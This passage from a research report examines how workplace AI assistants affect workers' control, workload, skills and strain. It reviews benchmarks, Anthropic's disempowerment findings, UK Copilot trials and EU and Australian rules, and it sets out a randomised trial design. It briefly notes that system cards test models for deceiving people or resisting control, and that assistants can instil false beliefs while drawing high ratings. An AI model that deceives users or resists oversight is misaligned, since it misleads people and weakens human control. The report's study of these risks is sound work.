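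A worker's job falls between the second and third layers. A target of 56 cases a day isn't part of the software or of how one person reads a draft, and it is too local to count as an effect on the economy. A study of the human interaction layer could still include it, because *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes that layer as covering who uses a system, for what purpose and in what setting. The researchers would have to get the target from the employer because the software doesn't record it.

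Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These typically cover the model's abilities, its response to dangerous requests and signs that it might deceive people or resist control. Some also include tests related to users' wellbeing, such as the tests of emotional reliance that OpenAI added to its GPT-5 card in October 2025. But OpenAI's tests score the model's replies, and system cards do not usually report effects on users' workload or skills at work.

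### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of how models affect users' control. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape their future through their own actions. The benchmark tests six behaviours, using 3,000 messages that a language model wrote to simulate users.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What the assistant should do |
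|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | Ask for the missing information |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value that conflicts with something like money | Respect that value |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | Point it out |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | Leave the decision to the user |
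| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without a direct explanation | Help the user work it out |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | Decline and explain its limits |

Another language model scores each reply. It starts at 10 and deducts points for listed faults, with a minimum score of zero. In one learning test, a student asks why a statistic keeps falling and wants to work out the reason. A reply that explained the reason lost 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for requiring no thought, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for not helping with future problems. These deductions total 18, so the reply scored zero. A reply that asked guiding questions and suggested a small experiment scored 10.

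Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 models and found generally low to moderate support for agency. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. The team also compared the automatic scores for some replies with ratings by 468 people.

No real user learns or decides anything in these tests, so a high score shows only that an assistant behaves in a way that might help. Some of the behaviour could also be unwelcome at work. Guiding questions may help a trainee, but they may be one more demand on an accountant with an hour until a deadline. The team acknowledges such trade-offs, discourages people from treating the benchmark as a score to maximise, and recommends randomised trials of how these behaviours affect people.

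### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper.

They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or lead them to adopt value judgements that were not their own or to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The risks were concentrated in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and health. In some, users had Claude write entire romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged.

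The study is relevant to whose judgement prevails when people use AI, but it defines power very differently from job control. Sharma and colleagues ask whether people see and act clearly, whatever their circumstances. By this definition, a prisoner or a support worker with an impossible quota can be empowered, as long as they understand their situation and act on their own values. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need that skill to understand the world or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who has GPS is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

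In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. High satisfaction with an assistant is therefore poor evidence that its users have kept control.

### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. It classifies a conversation as augmentation if the user learns, works through a task in several steps or gets feedback, and as automation if the user hands over a task with little further involvement. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 52 percent of conversations in its chat product as augmentation and 45 percent as automation. The augmentation share was 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

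Anthropic's September 2025 report classified 77 percent of businesses' use of Claude within their own software as automation. The share later fell sharply, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows were classified.

These categories, like the levels of automation, don't record who decided how to divide the task, so augmentation doesn't necessarily mean that workers keep control. If an employee is required to work through every report with AI, step by step, that still counts as augmentation. The categories also don't reliably indicate how demanding the work is, since going back and forth with an assistant can be absorbing or exhausting.

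### What a conversation log leaves out

Two support workers could have identical conversations with an assistant even though one chose the workload and the other did not. Each might paste in 60 complaints and ask for replies, one to clear a backlog before a holiday and the other because they have to answer 60 a day or lose a bonus. The logs also can't show whether either worker could have written the replies alone, or whether they slept badly afterwards.

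People sometimes mention a deadline or a headache in a conversation, but those who don't may be just as busy or unwell. Strain and loss of skill develop over months, but privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to one conversation at a time, so they could not follow a person for that long. More detailed logs help only a little. Anthropic's June 2026 report breaks down usage by hour, which could reveal more work in the evening, but not whether people had started late that day or were working overtime.

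Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions. In April 2026 it launched a survey on how people think AI is changing their work. A survey can cover control and strain, but one that included only Claude users would miss the colleagues who check their work.

### The British government's Copilot trials

Employers could fill many of these gaps, because they know their staff's targets and can survey everyone. The British government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot are a good example of what large employers measure in practice.

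In the largest trial, the Government Digital Service (2025) gave the assistant to 20,000 civil servants for three months at the end of 2024. Users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. More than 70 percent agreed that it reduced the time they spent searching for information and doing mundane tasks, and over 80 percent did not want to give it up.

Twenty-six minutes a day is more than two hours a week, well above the 1.3 hours of email time that a licence saved in the trial by Dillon and colleagues. Copilot may also have saved the civil servants time on other tasks, but the 26 minutes is their own estimate, and their trial had no comparison group.

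The Department for Business and Trade (2025) was more cautious about its own trial of 1,000 Copilot licences. It asked users to keep diaries and watched some people do set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better. They also made slides faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. Most users were satisfied, but the department found no robust evidence that the time they saved had made them more productive.

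The Department for Work and Pensions later used a better design, comparing users with colleagues who had no licence. It estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day, and they also reported higher job satisfaction. But the two groups may have differed in other ways.

All three trials asked how long tasks took, which covers part of job demands. Their main results do not show whether people gained decision authority, got less help from colleagues or became less exhausted. Quality was measured only on work done with Copilot, so it could not reveal a loss of skill. These gaps are understandable in trials meant to decide whether to buy software, but some would have been easy to fill, because the government's own safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publishes the 35-question tool that covers demands, control and support.

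### The general duty to prevent stress

The European Framework Directive of 1989 does not mention AI, but it requires employers to assess and prevent all risks at work, including AI's effects on health. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026), the directive covers psychosocial risks only indirectly. These risks, such as excessive workload, weak autonomy and unclear management, come from the way work is organised.

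Parts of the directive are close to Karasek's theory. It requires employers to adapt work to the individual, and in particular to reduce monotonous work and work at a fixed pace. They must also consult workers about how new technology affects health and safety. An employer who introduces an ordinary assistant therefore has duties under the directive, even if it never gives anyone orders. A separate 1990 directive on screen work requires employers to check workstations for "problems of mental stress".

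Neither directive prescribes a questionnaire or a maximum workload, and national rules differ widely. Belgium, Sweden and Finland have specific laws on psychosocial risks, while Ireland has non-binding guidance. ISO 45003, a voluntary international standard from 2021, gives more detail. It lists job demands, job control, support and organisational change among the things employers should examine.

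Public agencies collect some data themselves. In a 2025 survey by the EU's safety agency, which the Research Service cites, 48 percent of workers said digital tools set the speed or pace of their work, and 28 percent said the tools had increased their workload. In the survey by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, software set the pace for only 5 percent. The figures for pace probably differ because the surveys asked different questions, since a full inbox can set someone's pace even if no software manages them. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI assistants.

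On 6 October 2026 the European Parliament voted 413 to 210 to ask the European Commission for specific rules on psychosocial risks (The Brussels Times, *MEPs urge EU executive to protect workers from psychosocial risks*, 2026). Williams Jimenez (2026), in *Parliament Has Spoken*, argues that employers should have to assess workload, working time, autonomy and role clarity, and act on the results. These assessments would cover demands and control directly. The vote creates no duties for employers, but the Commission has three months to respond.

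### European rules on algorithmic management

The EU's Platform Work Directive has the most specific rules on software that manages people, but it applies only to companies that organise work through digital platforms, such as Uber and Deliveroo. These companies must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss someone. The companies must also assess whether the systems create psychosocial risks, and must not use the systems to put workers under undue pressure.

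EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by 1 December. Without a national law, workers generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. But older laws offer some protection. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros for automated dismissals of drivers.

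The EU AI Act covers ordinary employers too, but only for specified high-risk uses, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes. At work, these include choosing whom to hire, promote or dismiss, allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, and evaluating performance. Employers who use AI for these purposes must inform workers beforehand and ensure human oversight (Pape, 2026, *Towards a quality jobs act*). The people who oversee the system need training and authority, but the Act does not limit how many decisions each of them must check, so an overseer could meet its requirements and still have an exhausting job.

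These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. The EU already bans using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore can't use such software to track staff stress in place of a questionnaire.

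An assistant that helps someone write a report is not a high-risk system under these rules, but it could become part of one if the employer used AI to rank staff by their conversations with it. Counting each person's queries, as the Chinese medical-device company did, doesn't require AI, so a similar quota in Europe would probably fall outside the AI Act. This gap may be common, since an OECD survey found that most of the software employers used to manage workers was not AI (reported in Stan, 2026, *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*).

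The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to such records because they contain personal data, and it restricts some fully automated decisions. But an employer can handle data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets, as Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*.

### The proposed Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission plans to close some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act. Its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management and psychosocial risks among its subjects. As of 30 November 2026, the Commission had not published the proposal, but the commissioner in charge hoped it would do so in early December. Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it.

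Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess risks to health and autonomy before they introduce a system and for as long as they use it. They also want unions to negotiate over how the system works, because workers have little influence if they first hear about it just before it is introduced. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting the workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. According to Pape, the employers' group BusinessEurope argues that job quality is hard to measure and warns that too much regulation could make companies less competitive.

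For users of AI assistants, the chapter on psychosocial risks may matter more than the one on algorithmic management. A duty to assess workload would help a lawyer who has to check twice as many AI drafts, but rules on software that manages workers would not.

### New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales has added digital work systems to its general safety law. SafeWork NSW, the state's safety regulator, explains in *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* that a digital work system means "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which is broad enough to include an ordinary AI assistant. Businesses will have to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that their use of such a system does not put workers' health at risk.

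Another duty, which applies only to software that allocates work, requires businesses to consider specific risks, including excessive workloads, performance metrics, surveillance and discrimination, according to the legal journal LSJ. Union officials with an entry permit who suspect a breach will be able to inspect a system after giving at least 48 hours' notice.

The Act became law on 18 February 2026, but in April only its provisions on preparing guidelines for these inspections were in force. The main duties begin by proclamation after SafeWork NSW publishes the guidelines.

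| Rule | Does it reach an ordinary AI assistant? | Does it reach algorithmic management? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Framework Directive | Yes, through general health duties | Yes | In force |
| ISO 45003 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |
| GDPR | Yes, for personal data | Yes, for personal data and some automated decisions | In force |
| Platform Work Directive | No | Yes, on digital platforms | National laws due 2 December 2026, most countries late |
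| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No, unless the employer puts it to a listed use | Yes, if it is AI with a listed use | From 2 December 2027 |
| New South Wales, general duty | Yes | Yes | Not in force in April 2026 |
| New South Wales, duty on allocating work | No, unless it allocates work | Yes, if it allocates work | Not in force in April 2026 |
| Quality Jobs Act | Depends on the text | Planned | No proposal by 30 November 2026 |

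### How much of the model these measures cover

Job demands get the most attention, mainly through measures of time saved. Several laws address workers' decision authority, but developers and employers rarely ask workers about it. Workers' skill without AI and support from colleagues get the least attention.

| Part of the model | AI developers | British Copilot trials | Laws and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
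| Demands | Type of task and time of use | Users' estimates of time saved, some observed tasks | General duty to prevent risks from workload, with no set measure |
| Control | Who does more of the task, and whether the model leaves major decisions to the user | No measure of decision authority | Consultation, human oversight and limits on automated decisions |
| Skill | Whether the model encourages simulated users to learn | Quality of work with Copilot, no test without it | No required test of workers' skills |
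| Support | Whether the model discourages reliance on it as a friend or adviser | No measure of help from colleagues | Covered by ISO 45003, which is voluntary |
| Strain | Signs of distress or vulnerability in conversations | Job satisfaction in one trial, no measure of burnout | General duty to protect health, plus occasional national and EU surveys |

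## How should a deployment evaluation be designed?

A deployment evaluation is a study of how an AI system affects the people who use it in real work. A large employer can usually learn most by giving the system to a random half of its teams, leaving the other half as they are for a year, and comparing the two halves before and during that year.

Suppose an insurer has 1,200 claims handlers in 120 teams of ten. It wants to introduce an AI agent that reads each claim file and drafts a decision for the handler to check.

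### The effect to estimate

The insurer must decide whether to evaluate the agent alone, with targets, training and staffing unchanged, or the whole package of the agent and the other changes managers plan. The agent alone might reduce staff workload even if the package increases it. The package's effect matters most to staff because it is what they will experience. But if the package does harm, the insurer needs an estimate for the agent alone to decide whether to change the software or the targets.

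The insurer should write down the conditions of use in either case, because they are part of what it is testing. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a 17-day trial at Alibaba with 647 customer service workers, some of whom supervised an AI agent. The company paid them for each chat suitable for AI, whether the agent or the worker handled it, and all chats counted equally towards their workload. If Alibaba had paid less for the agent's chats, workers might have had to supervise more of them to earn as much, and the software could have had a different effect.

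The insurer also has to choose between the average effect per worker and the average effect per team. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (2023) recommends making this choice before the analysis. Suppose control falls by 6 points in one team of 40 people and rises by 4 points in each of four teams of ten. The average worker has lost 1 point, but the average team has gained 2. The average per worker is the better main result here because strain affects people, not teams.

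### Individuals or teams

An evaluation needs the fewest people when it randomises individuals, which works when colleagues hardly affect each other. At Taobao, for example, 84 percent of support workers were fully remote, and Ni and colleagues report that one worker's performance did not directly affect another's.

Claims handlers share a queue and check each other's decisions. Suppose the insurer gives the agent to half of each team. The demands on those handlers fall by 4 points on a 100-point scale, but only because they pass more drafts to their colleagues for a second check, which raises the demands on the colleagues by 4 points. Comparing the two halves would make it look as if the agent lowers demands by 8 points, although the team's average has not changed. The comparison would also miss any rise in expectations that affected the whole team equally.

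Randomising whole teams avoids both errors as long as the teams work separately. Not all teams did in Moen and colleagues' (2016) trial of STAR, a programme that gave employees in an American company's IT division more control over when and where they worked and trained supervisors to support them. The researchers therefore split the division into 56 groups, combining some small teams that worked closely on the same software. They used the job strain model to predict that more control and support would improve well-being, which makes their trial a useful precedent for studies of AI.

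An employer can also measure how much work users pass to their colleagues. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a healthcare experiment in which researchers randomly chose two-thirds of the doctors and gave a chatbot to half of those doctors' patients. They could compare those doctors' other patients with the remaining doctors' patients, none of whom had a chatbot. A difference between these two groups would mean the doctors had changed how they worked. The insurer could likewise give the agent to half the handlers in 80 of its teams and compare the other half with handlers in the remaining 40 teams. But this would not show what happens to a team's norms when everyone in it has the agent.

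### Staggered rollout

In a stepped-wedge trial, every team starts without AI, and randomly chosen groups of teams get it at regular intervals until all of them have it. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (2015) says managers often accept this design when they would refuse an ordinary trial, because every team eventually gets the tool and an employer that has to introduce it gradually can do so in a fair order. In one example from the guide, 17 Dutch nursing homes introduced a programme for managing depression on five randomly assigned dates. The share of residents with depression fell by an estimated 7.3 percentage points.

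The main difficulty is that more teams have the agent late in the trial than early. If storms bring extra claims every winter and the last teams get the agent in December, the effects of the storms could be mistaken for effects of the agent. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* distinguishes comparing teams within the same period, which keeps the benefit of randomisation, from comparing each team before and after it switches. The insurer should rely mainly on comparisons within the same period, but these become impossible once the last teams have the agent. Staggered rollout is therefore a poor way to study slow effects such as loss of skill.

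*Reporting of stepped wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2018) adds that being unable to equip everyone at once does not by itself justify a staggered design. An employer with that problem can equip half its teams and wait to equip the rest. *Five questions* also says that, when the main purpose is to measure an effect, it is unethical to delay something everybody already believes is beneficial. The evidence on AI and strain is uncertain enough that a year's delay for half the teams is defensible.

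Staggering also adds little statistical precision if the employer measures every team beforehand. The 2015 guide gives an example with 20 groups, 50 measurements in each, and fairly close resemblance between members of the same group. A simple comparison has a 50 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Adding measurements from before the start raises the chance to almost 80 percent, and a staggered (stepped-wedge) design has only a slightly higher chance than that.

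The insurer should therefore measure all 120 teams, give the agent to 60 chosen at random, and offer it to the others after 12 months if it passes the evaluation. Mexico evaluated its universal health insurance in a similar way, with 74 clusters matched in pairs. The insurer could pair teams that handle the same kinds of claim and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the agent at the start.

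### Encouragement and withdrawal

If everyone already has the agent, the insurer could randomly choose some teams to receive training and reminders, then calculate the effect as in the Copilot trial. If the training and reminders raise regular use from 30 to 50 percent and lower average exhaustion by 1 point, the estimated fall is 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 points for the people who became regular users because of them.

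This calculation is valid only if encouragement affects exhaustion solely through use of the agent. Ni and colleagues checked a similar assumption in workers who had access to the assistant but never used it, and found that access had no significant effect on the main outcomes. In an office, though, a manager's reminders can themselves put pressure on workers. The design also needs a very large sample. If encouragement changes the behaviour of only a fifth of people, the average effect is a fifth as large, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people.

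In a planned withdrawal, the insurer switches the agent off for a while in randomly chosen teams. This is a good way to find out what people can still do alone, which accidental outages also showed in the customer support study. It doesn't measure the agent's total effect well, because switching the agent off doesn't undo what people have already learned or forgotten.

Complaints made while the agent is withdrawn are also hard to interpret. When Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed ten clinicians after the AI scribe trial, nearly all said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost the scribe. A rise in frustration during a week without the agent might reflect disappointment at losing it more than the difficulty of the work.

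### How many teams?

The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the employer wants to detect. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists (80 percent power). To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the study needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 people per group.

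An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small but worth detecting. In *Validation of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire Version III*, Swedish workers' scores on 100-point scales had a standard deviation of 20.1 for influence at work, which is close to decision authority, and 24.7 for burnout. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is about 4 points for influence and 5 for burnout. *Benchmarks for Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* treats 5 to 10 points as the smallest difference that matters on this questionnaire, so a trial with 392 people per group would probably detect a change that mattered.

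But 392 is enough only if everyone's answers are independent. Members of a team share a manager and a workload, so the tenth answer from a team adds less information than the first. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (team size − 1) × within-team correlation

With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. Each group then needs 392 × 1.45 = 569 people, or 57 teams. The insurer has 60 teams per group, so it has just enough.

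A correlation of 0.05 is reasonable for strain but may be too low for control. Finne, Christensen and Knardahl (2016), in *Psychological and Social Work Factors as Predictors of Mental Distress*, surveyed workers in 918 departments of Norwegian organisations. Their results imply the following sample sizes for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations:

| Outcome | Within-team correlation | Design effect | Teams of ten per group |
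|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 0.05 | 1.45 | 57 |
| Mental distress | 0.02 | 1.18 | 47 |
| Support from supervisor | 0.14 | 2.26 | 89 |
| Control over decisions | 0.17 | 2.53 | 100 |

People in the same department agree more about how much say they have than about how distressed they feel, probably because they share a manager and rules but have different lives outside work. If the insurer's teams are as alike as the Norwegian departments, 60 per group would be enough to detect a change in control of about 0.26 standard deviations, or 5 points. The detectable change may be smaller, since the insurer's teams all handle claims, while the Norwegian departments did many different kinds of work.

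Some employees will not answer, so the evaluation needs more teams. In the STAR trial, 70 percent of eligible employees took part at the start, and 85 percent of those were still taking part a year later, or about six in every ten eligible employees. With six answers per team and a correlation of 0.05, the insurer would need 82 teams per group instead of 57.

Surveying the same people before the agent arrives makes up for this, because the analysis can then adjust for how each person felt at the start. Finne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between people's distress at the start and two years later, so adjusting for the starting level removes roughly 0.67², or 45 percent, of the variation in later distress. The insurer would then need about 45 teams instead of 82, provided that team averages are as stable as individual scores.

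### A timetable

The insurer should measure both halves at the start and after 3, 6 and 12 months:

| Time | Questionnaire | Work records | Skill test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, before teams know their group | Demands, decision authority, skill discretion, support and burnout | Previous three months | Yes |
| 3 months | Short version with demands, authority and burnout | Yes | No |
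| 6 months | Full version | Yes | Yes |
| 12 months | Full version, plus interviews in some teams | Yes | Yes, plus a test with faulty drafts |

The records should cover claims per handler, work outside normal hours, and time spent checking other people's drafts. They should also cover the teams without the agent, since work can pass from one team to another.

The three-month survey can give early warning of problems, but it comes too soon for firm conclusions because people may still be enjoying the novelty or struggling to learn the agent. A year allows time for targets and norms to change, but a one-year study of 1,200 people is too short and too small to show effects on heart disease.

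### Testing skill without AI

Tsipursky recommends measuring accuracy, quality and time with AI, but only as a starting point. In the experiment with school students, even the guided chatbot raised practice scores without improving exam results.

The insurer could test handlers by asking them to decide four realistic claims in 45 minutes, during paid hours and without the agent. The test needs three versions, and different handlers should take them in different orders so that an easier version is not mistaken for an improvement. Assessors should not know which teams have the agent, and managers should not see individual results.

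The insurer needs the teams without the agent as a comparison to see how much learning the agent's users miss. Suppose handlers with the agent score 70 at the start and 69 after a year, while the other handlers improve from 70 to 75. The agent's users have barely changed, but they are now 6 points behind the others. The insurer should report the results for new recruits and experienced handlers separately.

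The final test should also cover over-reliance. Handlers would review ten of the agent's drafts, including two in which the insurer has planted a serious mistake. A handler who decides claims well without the agent but misses the planted mistakes may need more time to review each draft.

The insurer can test five randomly chosen people in each team instead of everyone and still detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, assuming a within-team correlation of 0.05. Three rounds of testing would take 1,350 hours, less than 0.1% of the handlers' working time in a year.

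If the tests show a loss of skill, the insurer can schedule regular days without the agent. It should not add these days during the trial unless it plans to keep them, because they would protect the skill it is trying to measure.

### Separating the agent's effect from management's

A trial with two groups cannot separate the agent's effect from the effect of the rules for using it. The insurer can separate them by keeping the rules mild in the first year and varying them in the second. In the first year, handlers choose whether to use the agent, and targets stay the same in all 120 teams.

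If the agent passes and every team gets it, the insurer can then randomly assign the teams to four sets of rules, with 30 teams in each. Suppose exhaustion averaged 40 points without the agent, and the results are:

| | Targets fixed | Targets raised |
|---|---|---|
| Use optional | 36 | 41 |
| Use required | 39 | 47 |

With mild rules, the agent lowers exhaustion by 4 points. With both strict rules, exhaustion is 7 points higher than without the agent, so management's decisions add 11 points. Requiring use adds 3 points by itself, raising targets adds 5, and the remaining 3 appear only when the insurer does both. An employer and a vendor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the agent exhausts people or relieves them if the employer tested only the strict version and the vendor only the mild one.

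Half of all teams have the requirement and half have the higher target, so each rule's effect can be measured by comparing 60 teams with the other 60. Detecting an extra effect from combining the rules takes about four times as many teams as detecting an equally large effect of one rule. Adding the two years together assumes that the agent's own effect stays the same in the second year.

The medical-device company changed the rule but not the tool when it cut its monthly minimum from 200 queries to 100. Its branches switched at different times, and Gong and colleagues found in the logs that employees' monthly query counts stayed clustered around 200 until their own branch switched. To check whether chance could explain the results, they shuffled the branches' switching dates 1,000 times. The effects on queries and sales estimated with the real dates were far larger than most of those estimated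 with shuffled dates.

Their study still had weaknesses that an employer could avoid. The dates were not assigned at random, and the sales figures came from only eight branches. Drawing the dates by lot and sending out a questionnaire on control and strain would have taken little effort.

People could reasonably object to raising workers' targets by lottery, so the insurer should test only targets it would otherwise impose on everyone, and drop them early if workers are clearly struggling.

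### Decision rules

When the insurer fixes its scoring rules, it should also decide what it will do with each possible result, and publish these decision rules to staff. They might be:

| Result after 12 months | Decision |
|---|---|
| More output or less exhaustion, with a fall in control or rise in exhaustion of 5 points ruled out | Extend the agent to all teams on the same terms |
| More output, but the data do not rule out a harm of 5 points | Keep the agent where it is and collect more data |
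| More output, but exhaustion or control clearly worse | Do not extend it, change the terms and measure again after three months |
| Skill without AI lower by at least 0.25 standard deviations | Add practice without the agent before extending it |
| No gain in output or in handlers' jobs | Stop using it |

The largest acceptable fall in control is 5 points here because smaller differences may not matter to people. The insurer needs evidence that the fall is smaller than this, which is a stricter test than finding no statistically significant fall. With 60 teams per group and the Norwegian correlation for control, the margin of error is about 3.6 points. If control falls by 1 point, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.6 to a rise of 2.6, so the agent passes. If it falls by 3 points, the interval runs from a fall of 6.6 to a rise of 0.6, so the agent fails because the true fall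 could easily be more than 5 points. The 3-point fall is not statistically significant, but it would be a mistake to report that the agent had no effect on control.

The hardest case is when output rises and strain worsens, because the employer benefits from a change that harms its staff. The insurer can use part of the gain to reduce the strain. If handlers used to settle 10 claims a day and now settle 12, a target of 11 would give them half the gain as time. If exhaustion then falls back to the other teams' level within three months, the pace was probably the cause. If it does not, checking the drafts may itself be the problem, and the insurer could give handlers fewer drafts to check or let them decide which claims the agent handles. If that also fails, the insurer should withdraw the agent, even if output falls.

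The evaluation also needs a rule for stopping early. For example, evaluators could suspend the trial in the affected teams if there is a clear rise of 10 points in exhaustion at three months.

### Practical objections

Staff may refuse to work without AI, as many of METR's developers did. The insurer can avoid much of this by starting the evaluation before anyone has the agent, since people miss a tool less if they have never used it. Teams waiting for the agent will also be more patient if they know when the decision about them is due. Where everyone already relies on AI, it is usually too late to compare work with and without it, but the employer can still randomise the rules for using it, or compare the existing assistant with a new agent.

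Some people in the waiting teams will use AI anyway, and some people given the agent will not use it. The analysis should still count everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to, because people who don't follow their assignment differ from those who do. Moen and colleagues did this even for the seven people in the STAR groups who attended none of the training.

The tool will probably change during the study. Afshar and Baumann could not control updates to the AI scribe they tested and had no guarantee of being told about them, so they checked clinicians' work records for sudden shifts over rolling two-week periods and investigated any they found. Comparing teams at the same date is fair, but the result is an average over several versions of the product.

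If a larger change happens during the rollout, the results from before and after it may need to be analysed separately. When the company in the STAR trial announced a merger halfway through the rollout, Moen and colleagues analysed the groups that had started before the announcement separately from those that started after it. Employees in the later groups openly doubted that the programme would survive. The insurer could do the same if an update made the agent issue decisions instead of drafting them. The version it tested may have been replaced by the time the results arrive, but the findings about targets and compulsory use will probably still apply to the next one.

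Workers may be afraid to answer honestly, especially if they suspect that the agent will replace them. In the STAR trial, interviewers from an independent research team questioned people confidentially and on company time. The invitations described a study of work, family and health and did not mention STAR, so people were less likely to answer according to their opinion of the programme. The insurer could likewise present its questionnaire as a survey of working conditions, as long as it tells staff separately that it is evaluating the agent and how it will use their answers.

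Missing answers can also make a harmful tool look safe. In the Norwegian study, people with more distress at the start were less likely to answer again two years later. If more people stop answering in teams with the agent than in teams without it, the insurer should treat that as a warning.

Small firms do not have enough people for such a trial. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) points out that randomising teams or offices is so expensive that mostly large, wealthy firms do it, while most employees work in smaller workplaces that nobody studies. A firm that split 30 employees into two groups of 15 could detect only a difference of about one standard deviation (20 points on the influence scale) or larger. The paper proposes simulating how a workforce would respond to different rollouts. That might help a firm choose what to try, but the simulation's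 accuracy depends on field evidence, and small firms have little of it.

Repeated measurement helps more. Afshar and Baumann planned for an 85 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.44 standard deviations with 66 clinicians. The clinicians got the scribe in week 1, 7 or 13 and answered the same questions before and after. That approach suits people who work fairly independently. Small firms could also pool their results through a trade association, with a lottery to decide which firms start first. Reaching 392 people per group would take 27 firms of 30 people, and more if colleagues' answers resemble each other. A firm that can do none of this can still run the questionnaire, ask people what has changed and act on their answers, without claiming to know that AI was the cause.

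The hardest objection to answer is that employers may not want to know the result. The 2015 guide notes that politicians also avoid trials, because a trial can embarrass them or anger the people who have to wait. Some employers can be persuaded that knowing the result would benefit them. At the medical-device company, for example, sales rose after it lowered its query target.

A firm that profits from an exhausting pace has a reason not to measure it. An unwelcome finding would be harder to suppress if the firm agreed the decision rules with a union or works council and let an outside researcher hold the data and publish the results. An employer that wants to avoid the finding will not agree to either, so it will probably evaluate the deployment only if a law or collective agreement requires it.
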